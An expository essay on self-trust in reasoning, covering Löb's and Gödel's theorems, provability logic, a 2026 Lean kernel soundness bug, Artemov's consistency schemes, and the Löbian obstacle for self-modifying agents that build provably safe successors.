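# How an agent can represent that its own reasoning may be unsound

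## Wrong facts and faulty reasoning

A reasoner can hold false beliefs, or it can draw faulty inferences from what it believes. Faulty inference raises an old puzzle in logic and epistemology, because a reasoner can check its own reasoning only by using that same reasoning. Logicians have studied the puzzle in formal systems of arithmetic, and philosophers have studied it in people who have grounds to distrust their own judgement. Researchers on artificial agents study it in machines that must decide whether to rely on their own proofs.

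Two bookkeepers each have to add two prices, 58 and 67, which total 125. The first copies 58 as 53, adds correctly and gets 120. The second copies both prices correctly but never learned to carry. In the units column, she adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes 5 and drops the 1. In the tens column, she adds 5 and 6 to get 11, so her total is 115.

Both now recheck their entries against the price tags. The first finds the 53, corrects it, and gets the right total. The second finds nothing, because her entries contain no mistake. If she adds the column again, she gets 115 again and may well feel surer of it. Her method also gives the right answer when there is nothing to carry, as with 52 and 31, for which she gets 83.

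*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) draws on diagnostic programs that had analyzed thousands of pupils' work, much of it subtraction. It distinguishes slips, where a pupil does something he did not mean to do, from bugs, which are precise, faulty variants of the correct procedure. For example, a pupil may borrow from the next column in every problem, whether or not he needs to, perhaps because he has only seen examples that needed it. The paper attributes a bug to a pupil only if the bug reproduces all his answers on a test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. Taking more care does not help such a pupil, because he is already following his rule correctly.

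A reasoner's *inference procedure* is the set of rules it uses to get from its inputs to new conclusions or new degrees of belief. A *factual error* is a false belief about the world in a reasoner whose rules are not defective. An *inference fault* is a defect in the rules, so that good inputs can lead to bad conclusions.

An agent cannot fully remove the distinction between wrong facts and faulty reasoning by writing its rules down as further facts and checking them along with the rest. Lewis Carroll showed why in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise grants two premises but declines to draw the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles writes down a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The Tortoise grants that too and still does not draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs a fourth premise, and so on without end. Weatherson (2009), in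 *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, concludes from the story that rules of inference cannot all be premises. The second bookkeeper could write her method on the first page of the ledger and compare it with a textbook, which would help, but making the comparison also takes reasoning, and that reasoning follows rules she has not written down.

### Reasoning as a formal system

The cleanest model of a reasoner is a *formal system*, which consists of a set of axioms and rules of inference. A typical rule permits the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A *proof* is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The axioms and rules are precise enough for a machine to check, line by line, whether a given list is a proof.

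The standard example is *Peano arithmetic*, or PA. Its axioms specify how zero, counting up by one, addition and multiplication behave, and include induction: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that PA has infinitely many axioms because each property its language can express has its own instance of induction. A machine can still recognise each axiom.

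A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. A sound system must be consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, so an inconsistent system proves everything.

This has happened in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs for a small program, the kernel, to check. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and the kernel had accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, which no correct checker should accept. The kernel had failed to check one kind of argument, and according to the release note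 from Lean (2026), a malicious program could exploit the gap to get any theorem accepted. According to the developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the defect was in the implementation and not in Lean's underlying theory. A system can therefore have an inference fault even when its rules are sound on paper, because the fault depends on the rules it actually runs.

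Running the kernel again on the bogus proof would only have produced the same result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the usual safeguard is a second checker written by someone else, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. A second checker can still fail, though. One such checker, nanoda, did not have the kernel's bug, but a week-old copy of it accepted Kumar's proof because of an unrelated bug. In August 2026 the developers of Lean fixed another kernel fault, and nanoda had accepted the bogus proof in that case too.

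One can at least come across a proof of False, but a system can also be wrong without ever contradicting itself. Seeing how requires Kurt Gödel's method for translating statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Each symbol gets a number, so a formula becomes a sequence of numbers. That sequence can be packed into a single number, for instance by using its members as exponents of successive primes. The sequence 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factoring 600 gives the sequence back. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number too. Because checking a proof is mechanical, one can calculate whether a number p codes a proof of the formula with number n. PA can express this relation between p and n and carry out the calculation.

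The *provability predicate*, □φ, is the formula "there is a number that codes a proof of φ in PA". This is literally a claim about numbers, like "there is a number whose square is 1,369", but someone who knows the code can read it as the claim that PA proves φ. Similarly, the consistency of PA is expressed by the formula Con(PA), which abbreviates "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA".

Now add the negation of Con(PA) to PA as a new axiom. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, offers this as a consistent theory that proves a falsehood. The new axiom is false, because PA is consistent. But if it led to a contradiction, PA by itself could prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. (For readers who doubt that PA is consistent, Solovay notes that a much weaker arithmetic will do in its place.)

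The enlarged system proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. For each particular number, it also correctly proves that this number does not code such a proof. These theorems never produce a contradiction, because a finite proof cannot run through all the numbers one at a time. The obvious internal test, searching the theorems for a contradiction, will therefore never find one.

The enlarged system is also wrong about itself, because it proves its own inconsistency though it is consistent. It asserts that PA is inconsistent, and it can prove that any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in itself, since it contains all of PA. According to a column from Oxford University Press (2016), adding the true statement that such a theory is consistent makes it inconsistent, while adding the false statement that it is inconsistent leaves it consistent. A reasoner built this way could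 therefore accept a false report about its own consistency without contradiction, but not a true one.

The distinction between factual errors and faulty reasoning matters little for formal systems. A false axiom could be called a factual error, since the rules of inference in the enlarged system are the ordinary ones. But an axiom "if A then B" has much the same effect as a rule that leads from A to B, and it makes sense to count everything a theorem prover relies on in every proof as part of its inference procedure.

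A reasoner that works in PA and trusts PA would want to be able to state that whatever PA proves is true. No single formula of PA does this, because the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, a result that usually goes under Alfred Tarski's name. The nearest substitute is the *soundness scheme*, a list with one entry for each sentence φ:

□φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ")

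For each arithmetical sentence φ, there is a statement "if PA proves φ, then φ". When φ is 0 = 1, this statement amounts to Con(PA), the claim that PA is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false. Consistency is therefore only one of many such statements. All of them are true, but by Löb's theorem PA proves one only when it already proves φ, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the trivial case.

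An agent needs the rest of the list when it relies on proofs it has not checked itself. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that is allowed to take some action once it has verified a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A. The machine now knows that A is provable (□A), but it needs the list's entry for A (□A → A) to conclude A. Without that entry, it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

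### Reasoning in degrees of belief

Most beliefs lack proofs, and much reasoning only makes a conclusion more or less likely. Philosophers model this with *credences*, degrees of belief between 0 and 1, where 0 is certainty that a claim is false and 1 is certainty that it is true. The credences a reasoner starts from are its *prior*. The standard rule for *updating* them is conditionalization. After learning E, the reasoner sets its new credence in a hypothesis H to its old credence in H given E. Weatherson remarks that modern Bayesians seem to think they need no other rule of inference.

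Suppose a coin has heads on both sides, but a gambler gives that possibility a credence of only 1 in 1,000 and assigns the rest to the coin being fair. A two-headed coin always lands heads, and a fair one does so half the time, so by Bayes' rule each toss that lands heads doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed. Ten heads in a row multiply those odds by 1,024, moving them from 999 to 1 against to slightly better than even. The gambler can therefore correct a badly misplaced initial belief by applying the rule to the evidence.

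Now suppose the prior credence in the two-headed coin is exactly 0. Doubling zero gives zero, so even ten thousand heads in a row change nothing. This can be described as both a false belief about a coin and a defective way of learning about coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out that under conditionalization, the old conditional credences determine every change of belief. A prior is therefore both a set of opinions and a set of instructions for what to do with evidence. A missing hypothesis causes the same problem. A gambler who has never thought of two-headed coins has no credence in them at all, and conditionalization only redistributes credence among possibilities already on the list, without any step for adding a new one.

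A rough test for most of these borderline cases is whether the reasoner's existing rules would properly handle the correction if it arrived as another piece of evidence. By this test, the gambler's prior of 1 in 1,000 is a factual error. The prior of zero and the missing hypothesis fail the test, and they behave like inference faults whatever we call them. The test is rough because a prior of 1 in 10³⁰⁰ passes, even though correcting it takes about a thousand heads in a row and most gamblers would run out of money first.

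Credences can also be about credences. "The patient has an embolism" is a first-order claim, about the world. "My credence in an embolism is 0.9" and "my credence in an embolism is higher than it ought to be" are second-order claims, about the believer. The two kinds can conflict, as in an example from the philosopher David Christensen that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt retells. A doctor has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. She has learned nothing new about the patient, and a well-rested colleague who had reached the same diagnosis from the same tests would have no reason to become less confident. But it seems that she should lower her confidence somewhat, or at least go over the case again, because she now has evidence that her reasoning may be faulty tonight, even though it may also be perfectly sound.

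Other people can easily doubt the doctor's judgement, but when she doubts it herself, she relies on the same judgement she is doubting, and it is not obvious that this is coherent. Can a reasoner coherently affirm that its own reasoning is sound? If not, can it suspect a fault without losing its grounds for the suspicion?

Faulty reasoning also needs a different kind of correction from a wrong fact. Socrates was sure that he lacked the answers to his most important questions, but he trusted his way of looking for them, so he could go around Athens asking. Descartes doubted the faculties themselves, including sense perception. The second bookkeeper has Descartes's problem but does not know it. A *correction channel* is the route by which information about an error reaches a reasoner and changes the reasoner. The first bookkeeper only needs to look at the price tag again, but the second needs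 a channel that changes how she adds. If she opens the till and finds 125 where her ledger led her to expect 115, she has evidence of her error, but she has to interpret it with the rules she already has. She may well conclude that a customer overpaid by 10, enter the new number in the ledger, and keep adding the same way.

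## A theorem prover asked whether its proofs can be trusted

Weaver's machine could not conclude A from the fact that a proof of A existed, because it lacked the statement "if A is provable, then A". The machine would gain nothing by proving that statement itself. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it already proves φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent, is the special case in which φ is a contradiction.

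Both theorems also apply to other systems, provided that a machine can recognise their axioms and that they contain enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. "Enough" here means enough to satisfy three *derivability conditions*, which Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, sets out. For PA they are:

- **D1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
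- **D2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because PA can check any particular proof by calculation. D2 holds because PA can prove that joining any proof of φ → ψ to any proof of φ and adding one line makes a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 carried out inside PA. Very weak systems can fail these conditions, especially D3. Grobner's example is Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction. He also notes that D1 and D2 are enough for Gödel's theorem if one alters the consistency statement slightly, a trick due to the logician R. G. Jeroslow.

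### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. To build it, take a formula with a blank for a number and fill the blank with the formula's own code number. A machine can calculate the code of the result. Now let B(x) be the formula "if filling formula number x with its own number gives a provable sentence, then φ". B has a code number too, say b. Let L be B(b). Filling formula number b with its own number gives B(b), which is L itself, so L amounts to "if L is provable, then φ". PA can follow this calculation, and therefore proves

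L ↔ (□L → φ)

Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then each of the following lines is a theorem of PA:

1. □φ → φ, by assumption.
2. L → (□L → φ), which is one half of the equivalence for L.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), by D1 from line 2.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), by D2 from line 3.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), by D2 again, applied to the right-hand side of line 4.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 1.
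9. L, from line 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
10. □L, by D1 from line 9.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

By line 7, PA has proved only that if L is provable then so is φ, which is true for any φ. Line 8 uses the assumption in line 1 to replace "φ is provable" with "φ", and the rest follows.

To get Gödel's theorem, let φ be 0 = 1. Line 1 then amounts to Con(PA), so if PA proved Con(PA), it would also prove line 11, which is now 0 = 1.

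*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) recounts that Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about a sentence H equivalent to its own provability. PA proves H, even though it is hard to see what could make H true or false. This follows from Löb's theorem because PA proves H ↔ □H, which includes □H → H.

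### What the theorem rules out

The second bookkeeper thought that 58 + 67 = 115. PA proves that the sum is 125, and therefore that it is not 115. But by Löb's theorem, PA cannot prove the statement "if PA proves that 58 + 67 = 115, then 58 + 67 = 115" unless it also proves the wrong sum. So PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove that it will never prove that 58 + 67 = 115.

The restriction also covers sentences whose truth is unknown. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved at the time. A mathematician with no opinion about the hypothesis might still say that if it is provable, it is true. If PA could prove that implication, it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

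PA has no such difficulty with a proof it can inspect. For any particular number n and sentence A, PA proves

"if n codes a proof of A, then A"

If n codes a proof of A, then PA proves A by that proof, and the conditional follows. If n does not, PA can prove this by calculation, and the conditional holds because its "if" part is false. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with first noticing that PA proves all these statements, and calls the principle *explicit reflection*.

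The statement □A → A differs from these because □A means that some number codes a proof of A without giving the number, so there is no specific proof to check. PA can therefore verify any specific proof, but it cannot prove the general claim that whatever it proves is true. An agent needs the general claim if it has to approve a successor's proofs before the successor writes them.

One could add the whole soundness scheme for PA as new axioms. The enlarged system could then infer A from "PA proves A". But it has more theorems than PA, so it has its own provability predicate and soundness scheme, and Löb's theorem applies to it just as it did to PA.

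### What PA and stronger systems can still prove

Any finite selection of PA's axioms makes a weaker system, and PA proves that each of these systems is consistent. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) attributes this result to Andrzej Mostowski. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, which is roughly the number of times "for all" and "there is" alternate. Logicians can rewrite any proof from a finite set of axioms so that no line exceeds some fixed level. PA can then show that the axioms are true in this limited sense, that the rules preserve this kind of truth, and that 0 = 1 lacks it.

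This seems close to a proof of Con(PA). A contradiction in PA would use only finitely many axioms, so it would already be a contradiction in one of the finite parts, and PA can prove this. PA can also prove the general statement "for every finite part, PA proves that the part is consistent". But to get from there to "every finite part is consistent", PA would have to infer that something is true from the fact that PA proves it, and Löb's theorem blocks that step.

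A stronger system, such as set theory or the proof language Lean, can prove that PA is sound because it can define truth for all arithmetical sentences at once. The proof shows that every axiom of PA is true of the natural numbers and that the rules of inference preserve truth, so everything PA proves is true. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes such a theorem, checked by Lean, for a version of PA with one harmless extra axiom. This proves that PA is sound, but it only helps someone who trusts Lean, whose kernel needed a repair earlier that year. If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency either. Anyone with specific doubts about PA's axioms would presumably have the same doubts about a system that contains them.

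### A prover that proves its own inconsistency

Solovay's enlarged system, E, is PA plus the negation of Con(PA). It is consistent but proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1.

Logicians make sense of E using *non-standard models*, structures that satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. Grobner shows that in any structure where E's axioms hold, the supposed proof of 0 = 1 must be one of these extra elements, so it does not correspond to any finite text that a person could write down or check.

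Since E proves its own inconsistency, it also proves that it is unsound. This does not contradict anything else in E, because deriving 0 = 1 from "E proves 0 = 1" would require an instance of E's soundness scheme that E lacks. A prover can therefore prove that it is unsound and still be consistent.

As a report of a fault, though, the assertion is useless. It is false, since E does not prove 0 = 1. E does prove a falsehood, the added axiom, but the assertion does not identify it. Because a contradiction implies everything, E also proves "E proves φ" for every sentence φ, so the assertion does not single out any theorem as more doubtful than another. When given an actual proof of A, E accepts A exactly as PA would.

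The assertion also doesn't block any inference, because E's rules still apply after E has proved itself unsound. Adding an axiom to a system never removes a theorem, so E still proves everything that PA proves. A doubt about one's own reasoning can affect later conclusions only if some rule connects the doubt to them, and ordinary formal systems have no such rule.

### Reasoners who believe in their own consistency

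The proof of Löb's theorem uses D1, D2, D3 and the sentence L, but not the fact that □ is about arithmetic. The logician Raymond Smullyan therefore proposed reading □φ as "the reasoner believes φ", as Ahrenbach recounts, and held that believers and proof systems are completely parallel in this respect. Under this reading, the conditions describe a reasoner who believes whatever she can work out by logic, notices each of her beliefs, and knows these things about herself.

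Suppose such a reasoner finds a note that reads "You will never believe this sentence". She also believes that she is consistent, and she reasons: "If I came to believe the note, I would notice that I believed it. But the note means that I don't believe it, so I would believe a contradiction. I am consistent, so this won't happen, and I will never believe the note. But that is what is written on it, so the note is true." She now believes the note, notices that she believes it, and so believes a contradiction.

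Her belief in her own consistency has made her inconsistent, even if she was consistent before. Without that belief, she could have concluded only "if I am consistent, I will never believe the note", which is harmless. In the proof above, the note corresponds to the sentence L, with φ as a contradiction, and her belief in her own consistency corresponds to line 1.

Ahrenbach calls this the "Consistency Disaster" and argues that it undermines the standard logics of knowledge and belief. KD45, the usual logic of belief, has an axiom that the agent never believes both a sentence and its negation, and the agent believes this axiom. S5, the usual logic of knowledge, includes "if the agent knows φ, then φ" for every φ. This is the full soundness scheme, so by Löb's theorem the agent would know every sentence, including false ones.

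Defenders of these logics can reply that sentences like L don't exist in their languages. Ahrenbach answers that people can clearly understand such sentences, and that logicians already add self-referring definitions when they study common knowledge ("everybody knows φ, and everybody knows this"). The first point is good, but the second is weaker, because the self-reference in that definition is in a plain assertion, while in L it is in the "if" part of a conditional. S5 with common knowledge added is consistent, so a logic can allow the self-reference used in common knowledge without allowing the kind in L.

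The result shows that an idealised reasoner cannot satisfy all the conditions, be capable of self-reference and believe in her own consistency at the same time, which is why some logicians have looked for conditions to weaken. It does not show that an ordinary person who thinks her beliefs are consistent is thereby inconsistent, because nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs or notices every belief they hold.

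### Limiting the length of proofs

Real provers have limited time and memory, and a fixed limit does, in a sense, remove the problem. We write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". If k is a million, there are only finitely many texts to check, so PA can prove □ₖφ → φ for any sentence φ. Either one of the texts proves φ, in which case PA proves φ as well, or PA can verify that none of them does.

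But such a result covers only one limit on proof length. Critch proved that Löb's theorem applies again when the limit is a variable. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose PA proves in a single theorem that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) only has to grow fast enough compared with the logarithm of k.

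The logarithm comes from the number of digits in k. Critch's proof follows the eleven lines above, with a self-referring sentence L(k) for each k. A single fixed text gives the argument for all large k, and writing a particular k into it gives a proof for that k. This takes about as many characters as k has digits. For large k that is far below the limit, so the proof the argument needs is always short enough to count.

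Critch applied the bounded theorem to two copies of a program called FairBot. Each copy reads the other's code and searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that the other will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise refuses. The copies cooperate when k is large, although it looks as if both searches would fail because each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. Let p(k) be "the two copies cooperate". From the code alone, PA can prove that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then both copies will find it and cooperate. By the bounded theorem, PA therefore proves p(k) for all large k. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument.

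Here the effect is useful because the programs make the sentence true by finding its proof. Finding a proof of a sentence like 58 + 67 = 115 would not make it true, and a general proof of self-trust would only yield a false theorem.

The bounded theorem had a gap. In place of D3, it needs a bound on how much longer a proof gets when PA has to prove that a proof of a given length exists. Critch left this bound as an unspecified function and gave reasons to expect it to grow in proportion to the length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much looser bound for a concrete version of PA. The new length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the old length, which is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs that are extremely short compared with k. Lean has checked the whole development, which is about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. Proving this bound takes up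 about 96,000 of those lines.

The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols.

For each m, PA can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction with at most m symbols, but the proof of this statement must grow with m. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) reviews the results by Harvey Friedman, Pavel Pudlák and others. The shortest proof has a length at most polynomial in m, but it must have at least m^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. This lower bound gives another route to Gödel's theorem. If PA proved the statement for all m at once, it could prove each instance by substituting the number m, which would add only about log m symbols. For large m,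 that proof would have fewer than m^ε symbols, which contradicts the lower bound.

A prover may also be unable to certify, within its own limit, that a search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that the program itself will answer "no". It answers "yes" if it finds such a proof and "no" otherwise. In a sound system no such proof can exist, because finding it would make the program answer "yes" and so make the proof's conclusion false. The search therefore fails, and the program answers "no". A certificate of at most k symbols showing that the search failed and what the program does next would be such a proof, so this search cannot have one.

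### Artemov's proof of consistency as a scheme

Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but disputes what people usually conclude from it. Con(PA) is a single formula that begins "for every x". PA cannot restrict x to the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the formula also has to hold of the extra elements in non-standard models, none of which codes a real proof. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency as David Hilbert originally meant it, which concerned only actual, finite derivations. He would instead express consistency as a scheme, with a separate statement for each number n: "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

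PA proves each of these statements by calculation, but a finite proof cannot consist of infinitely many calculations. Artemov therefore defines a proof of a scheme as a *selector* together with a *verifier*. The selector is a procedure s that computes a proof for each n. The verifier is a single proof in PA that, for every x, s(x) is a proof of the statement about x. Artemov's selector takes a derivation, calculates how complex its lines are, and chooses a definition of truth that covers formulas of that complexity. It then produces a proof that every line of the derivation is true in this sense and that 0 = 1 is not. PA can verify that this always works. From this, Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency and that the supposed logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI is gone.

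The result is more than a list of calculations, because PA proves that it proves every instance of its own consistency. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a contribution to a 2019 mailing-list debate, compares this with the theorem that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. PA proves each instance of that theorem, but there is no obvious reason why it should prove that it proves them all.

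The same contribution nevertheless calls Artemov's notion very weak, and Grobner's version of the construction shows why. His selector takes a number x. If x does not code a proof of 0 = 1, the selector outputs the calculation that shows this. If x does code one, the selector derives "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" anyway, since anything follows from a contradiction. The result is a valid proof in both cases, so the verifier works without assuming that the system is consistent, and an inconsistent system could have the same certificate.

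Gadsby shows that, for any property of numbers that a machine can check, PA proves the corresponding scheme in Artemov's sense exactly when it proves "if PA is consistent, then every number has the property". When the property is "does not code a proof of 0 = 1", that sentence becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". Gadsby does not take sides on whether the scheme should be called consistency. He shows that such proofs have other uses, such as reducing the consistency of one system to that of another, but PA cannot prove the consistency of PA plus Con(PA) this way.

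Artemov calls selectors like Grobner's "gerrymandered" and excludes them. He requires an informal mathematical proof of consistency first, and uses the formal version only to check that this proof uses no assumptions from outside PA. He adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also depends on an informal judgement, because PA proves some contrived consistency formulas. This is a fair reply about what "consistency" should mean, but it relies on the informal proof, which uses PA's induction axioms for formulas of unlimited complexity. The proof therefore gives someone who suspects a fault in those axioms no new reason to rely on them.

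The scheme does not help Weaver's machine either. The verifier establishes that PA *proves* each statement "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". For any particular number, the machine can run the selector, check the resulting proof and accept the statement. To conclude that the statement holds for all numbers at once, it would need the premise that whatever PA proves is true. It lacks the corresponding premise for A, so it still has to fetch its assistant's proof.

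## An agent that builds a successor only if it can prove it safe

Weaver's machine could fetch its assistant's proof and check it. An agent deciding whether to build a successor has no proofs to check yet, so it must decide in advance whether to rely on all the proofs the successor will produce.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built a formal model of this decision. They refined it at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the later work also began. They call an agent *tiling* if it will approve building agents very similar to itself, so that one design repeats across generations like tiles across a floor.

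### The step the parent cannot take

Each agent in the model has a goal, a formal system T and a set of possible actions, which can include building another agent. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* gives the simplest rule for acting, which is that the agent takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action leads to the goal. A slightly looser version requires only a proof that the action is *safe*, meaning that it leads either to the goal or to nothing of importance. If the agent finds no such proof, it does nothing.

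Now suppose that a parent considers building a child with the same system T and the same rule. It would like to argue as follows:

1. If the child takes an action b, then T proves "b is safe".
2. If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
3. So every action the child takes is safe.
4. If the child takes no action, nothing of importance happens.
5. So building the child is safe.

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the child's code, which starts the motors only after checking a proof. Line 2 comes from the soundness scheme for T, which has one entry for each action b. By Löb's theorem, T proves such an entry only if it already proves that b is safe. To prove line 2 for every b, T would have to prove that every action open to the child is safe, including actions that would ruin the goal. If T is sound, it can't prove this, so the parent can't establish line 2 and doesn't build the child.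 This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

The parent gets stuck even if T is sound and the child is an exact copy of the parent. The parent's designers presumably believed that T was sound, and they used line 2 to conclude that the parent was safe. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) want an agent to be able to justify its successor by the same argument its designers used, but the parent cannot make that argument.

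The parent could avoid line 2 if it worked out which action the child would take and proved that one action safe. But then the parent would already have done all the child's thinking. According to MIRI's *New report*, a self-improving agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, because an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. MIRI calls this the *Vingean principle*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls the study of reliable ways to reason about agents smarter than the reasoner *Vingean reflection*. Under the principle, the parent in the model may prove things about "every action the child takes" but may not rely on knowing which action the child will take.

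The designers could also change the rule to let the parent build any child that acts only on proofs in T. If T is sound, this rule is safe, and the designers can see that it is. But it adds a special clause about offspring, which the agent cannot derive from its goal, and the clause doesn't cover a child with a different and perhaps better proof system. These drawbacks may be acceptable if the designers are content to fix the agent's logic permanently.

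### A countdown of weaker systems

The parent can prove line 2 if its system is stronger than the child's. Let T+1 be T with the soundness scheme for T added as axioms, in a form that also covers formulas with a variable: for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n). Let T+2 be T+1 with the soundness scheme for T+1 added, and so on. A parent that uses T+1 can prove line 2 for a child that uses T, because line 2 is one of the parent's axioms.

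Each child must then use a weaker system than its parent. Fallenstein and Soares start the hierarchy from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent seven levels above ZFC can rewrite itself seven times. It then uses ZFC itself and can't justify another rewrite this way.

The chain of successors still ends if the first agent starts infinitely high. Let T+ω contain the axioms of T+n for every n. An agent that uses T+ω can prove each T+n sound, but it has to give its child some particular T+n, and the countdown from there is finite. Logicians can extend the hierarchy far beyond ω using *ordinals*, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. But every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so these chains of successors end too.

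The children also lose mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and every way of playing eventually kills it. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height but not for all heights at once. PA+1 can prove it for all heights because PA proves that it has a proof for each height, and the added scheme permits the step from "PA proves it for each height" to "it is true for each height". A parent that uses PA+1 could therefore prove that every hydra eventually dies, but its child could not.

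Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a proposed program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement, runs into the same trouble. It cannot prove that a new machine using its present system is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares add a stranger difficulty. The machine must prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on as it is, so it needs an upper limit on how well it would do if it carried on. But it cannot prove that its own system is consistent. For all it can prove, it might later accept a bogus proof that leads it to take the best possible action, so it cannot prove that any rewrite would do better.

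### Four requirements and a failed repair

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted more from a solution than a way past line 2. They set four requirements:

- Indefinite tiling: the chain of successors has no built-in end, and no successor's system falls below some fixed strength.
- Coherent quantified belief: what an agent believes about "every n" agrees with what it believes, and expects to believe, about each n separately. PA falls short of this with the hydras.
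- Reflective trust: an agent that examines its own design is content to go on running it.
- Naturalistic trust: the agent treats itself and its successors as ordinary parts of the world. It has the same grounds for relying on a sound calculation whoever carried it out.

Loosening the rule for acting so that the agent only has to prove an action *approved* would let it do anything at all. An action is approved if it is safe or if T proves that it is approved. This definition refers to itself, but the method that produced the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem will produce such a formula. The definition is meant to ensure that any chain of proofs about proofs ends in a proof of safety. However, it makes "if T proves that b is approved, then b is approved" a theorem of T. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that b is approved, whatever b is. The formula is Henkin's sentence with an extra clause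 about safety, which does not affect this result.

### Theories that each vouch for the next

Another idea is to have each system prove the soundness of the next one instead of its own. Each theory in an infinite sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … would have PA's axioms and the soundness scheme for the next theory. A parent that uses T₀ could build a child that uses T₁, which could build one that uses T₂, and no agent would have to use a system weaker than PA.

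This simple form of the series fails. T₀ can prove that raising every index in a T₀ proof by one turns it into a T₁ proof. So if T₀ proved 0 = 1, T₁ would prove it too, and by the scheme for T₁, 0 would equal 1. Since 0 ≠ 1, T₀ has proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper blocks the collapse by attaching a condition to each scheme. Let C(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The new axioms of Tₙ now read:

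if C(n), then: if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ

For any particular number n, PA can prove or refute C(n) by calculation. If ZF is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, C(n) always holds. T₅ therefore proves C(5) and gets the soundness scheme for T₆ unconditionally. But to raise the indices of an arbitrary proof, T₀ would need to prove that C(n) holds for every n. That amounts to proving ZF consistent, which T₀ cannot do.

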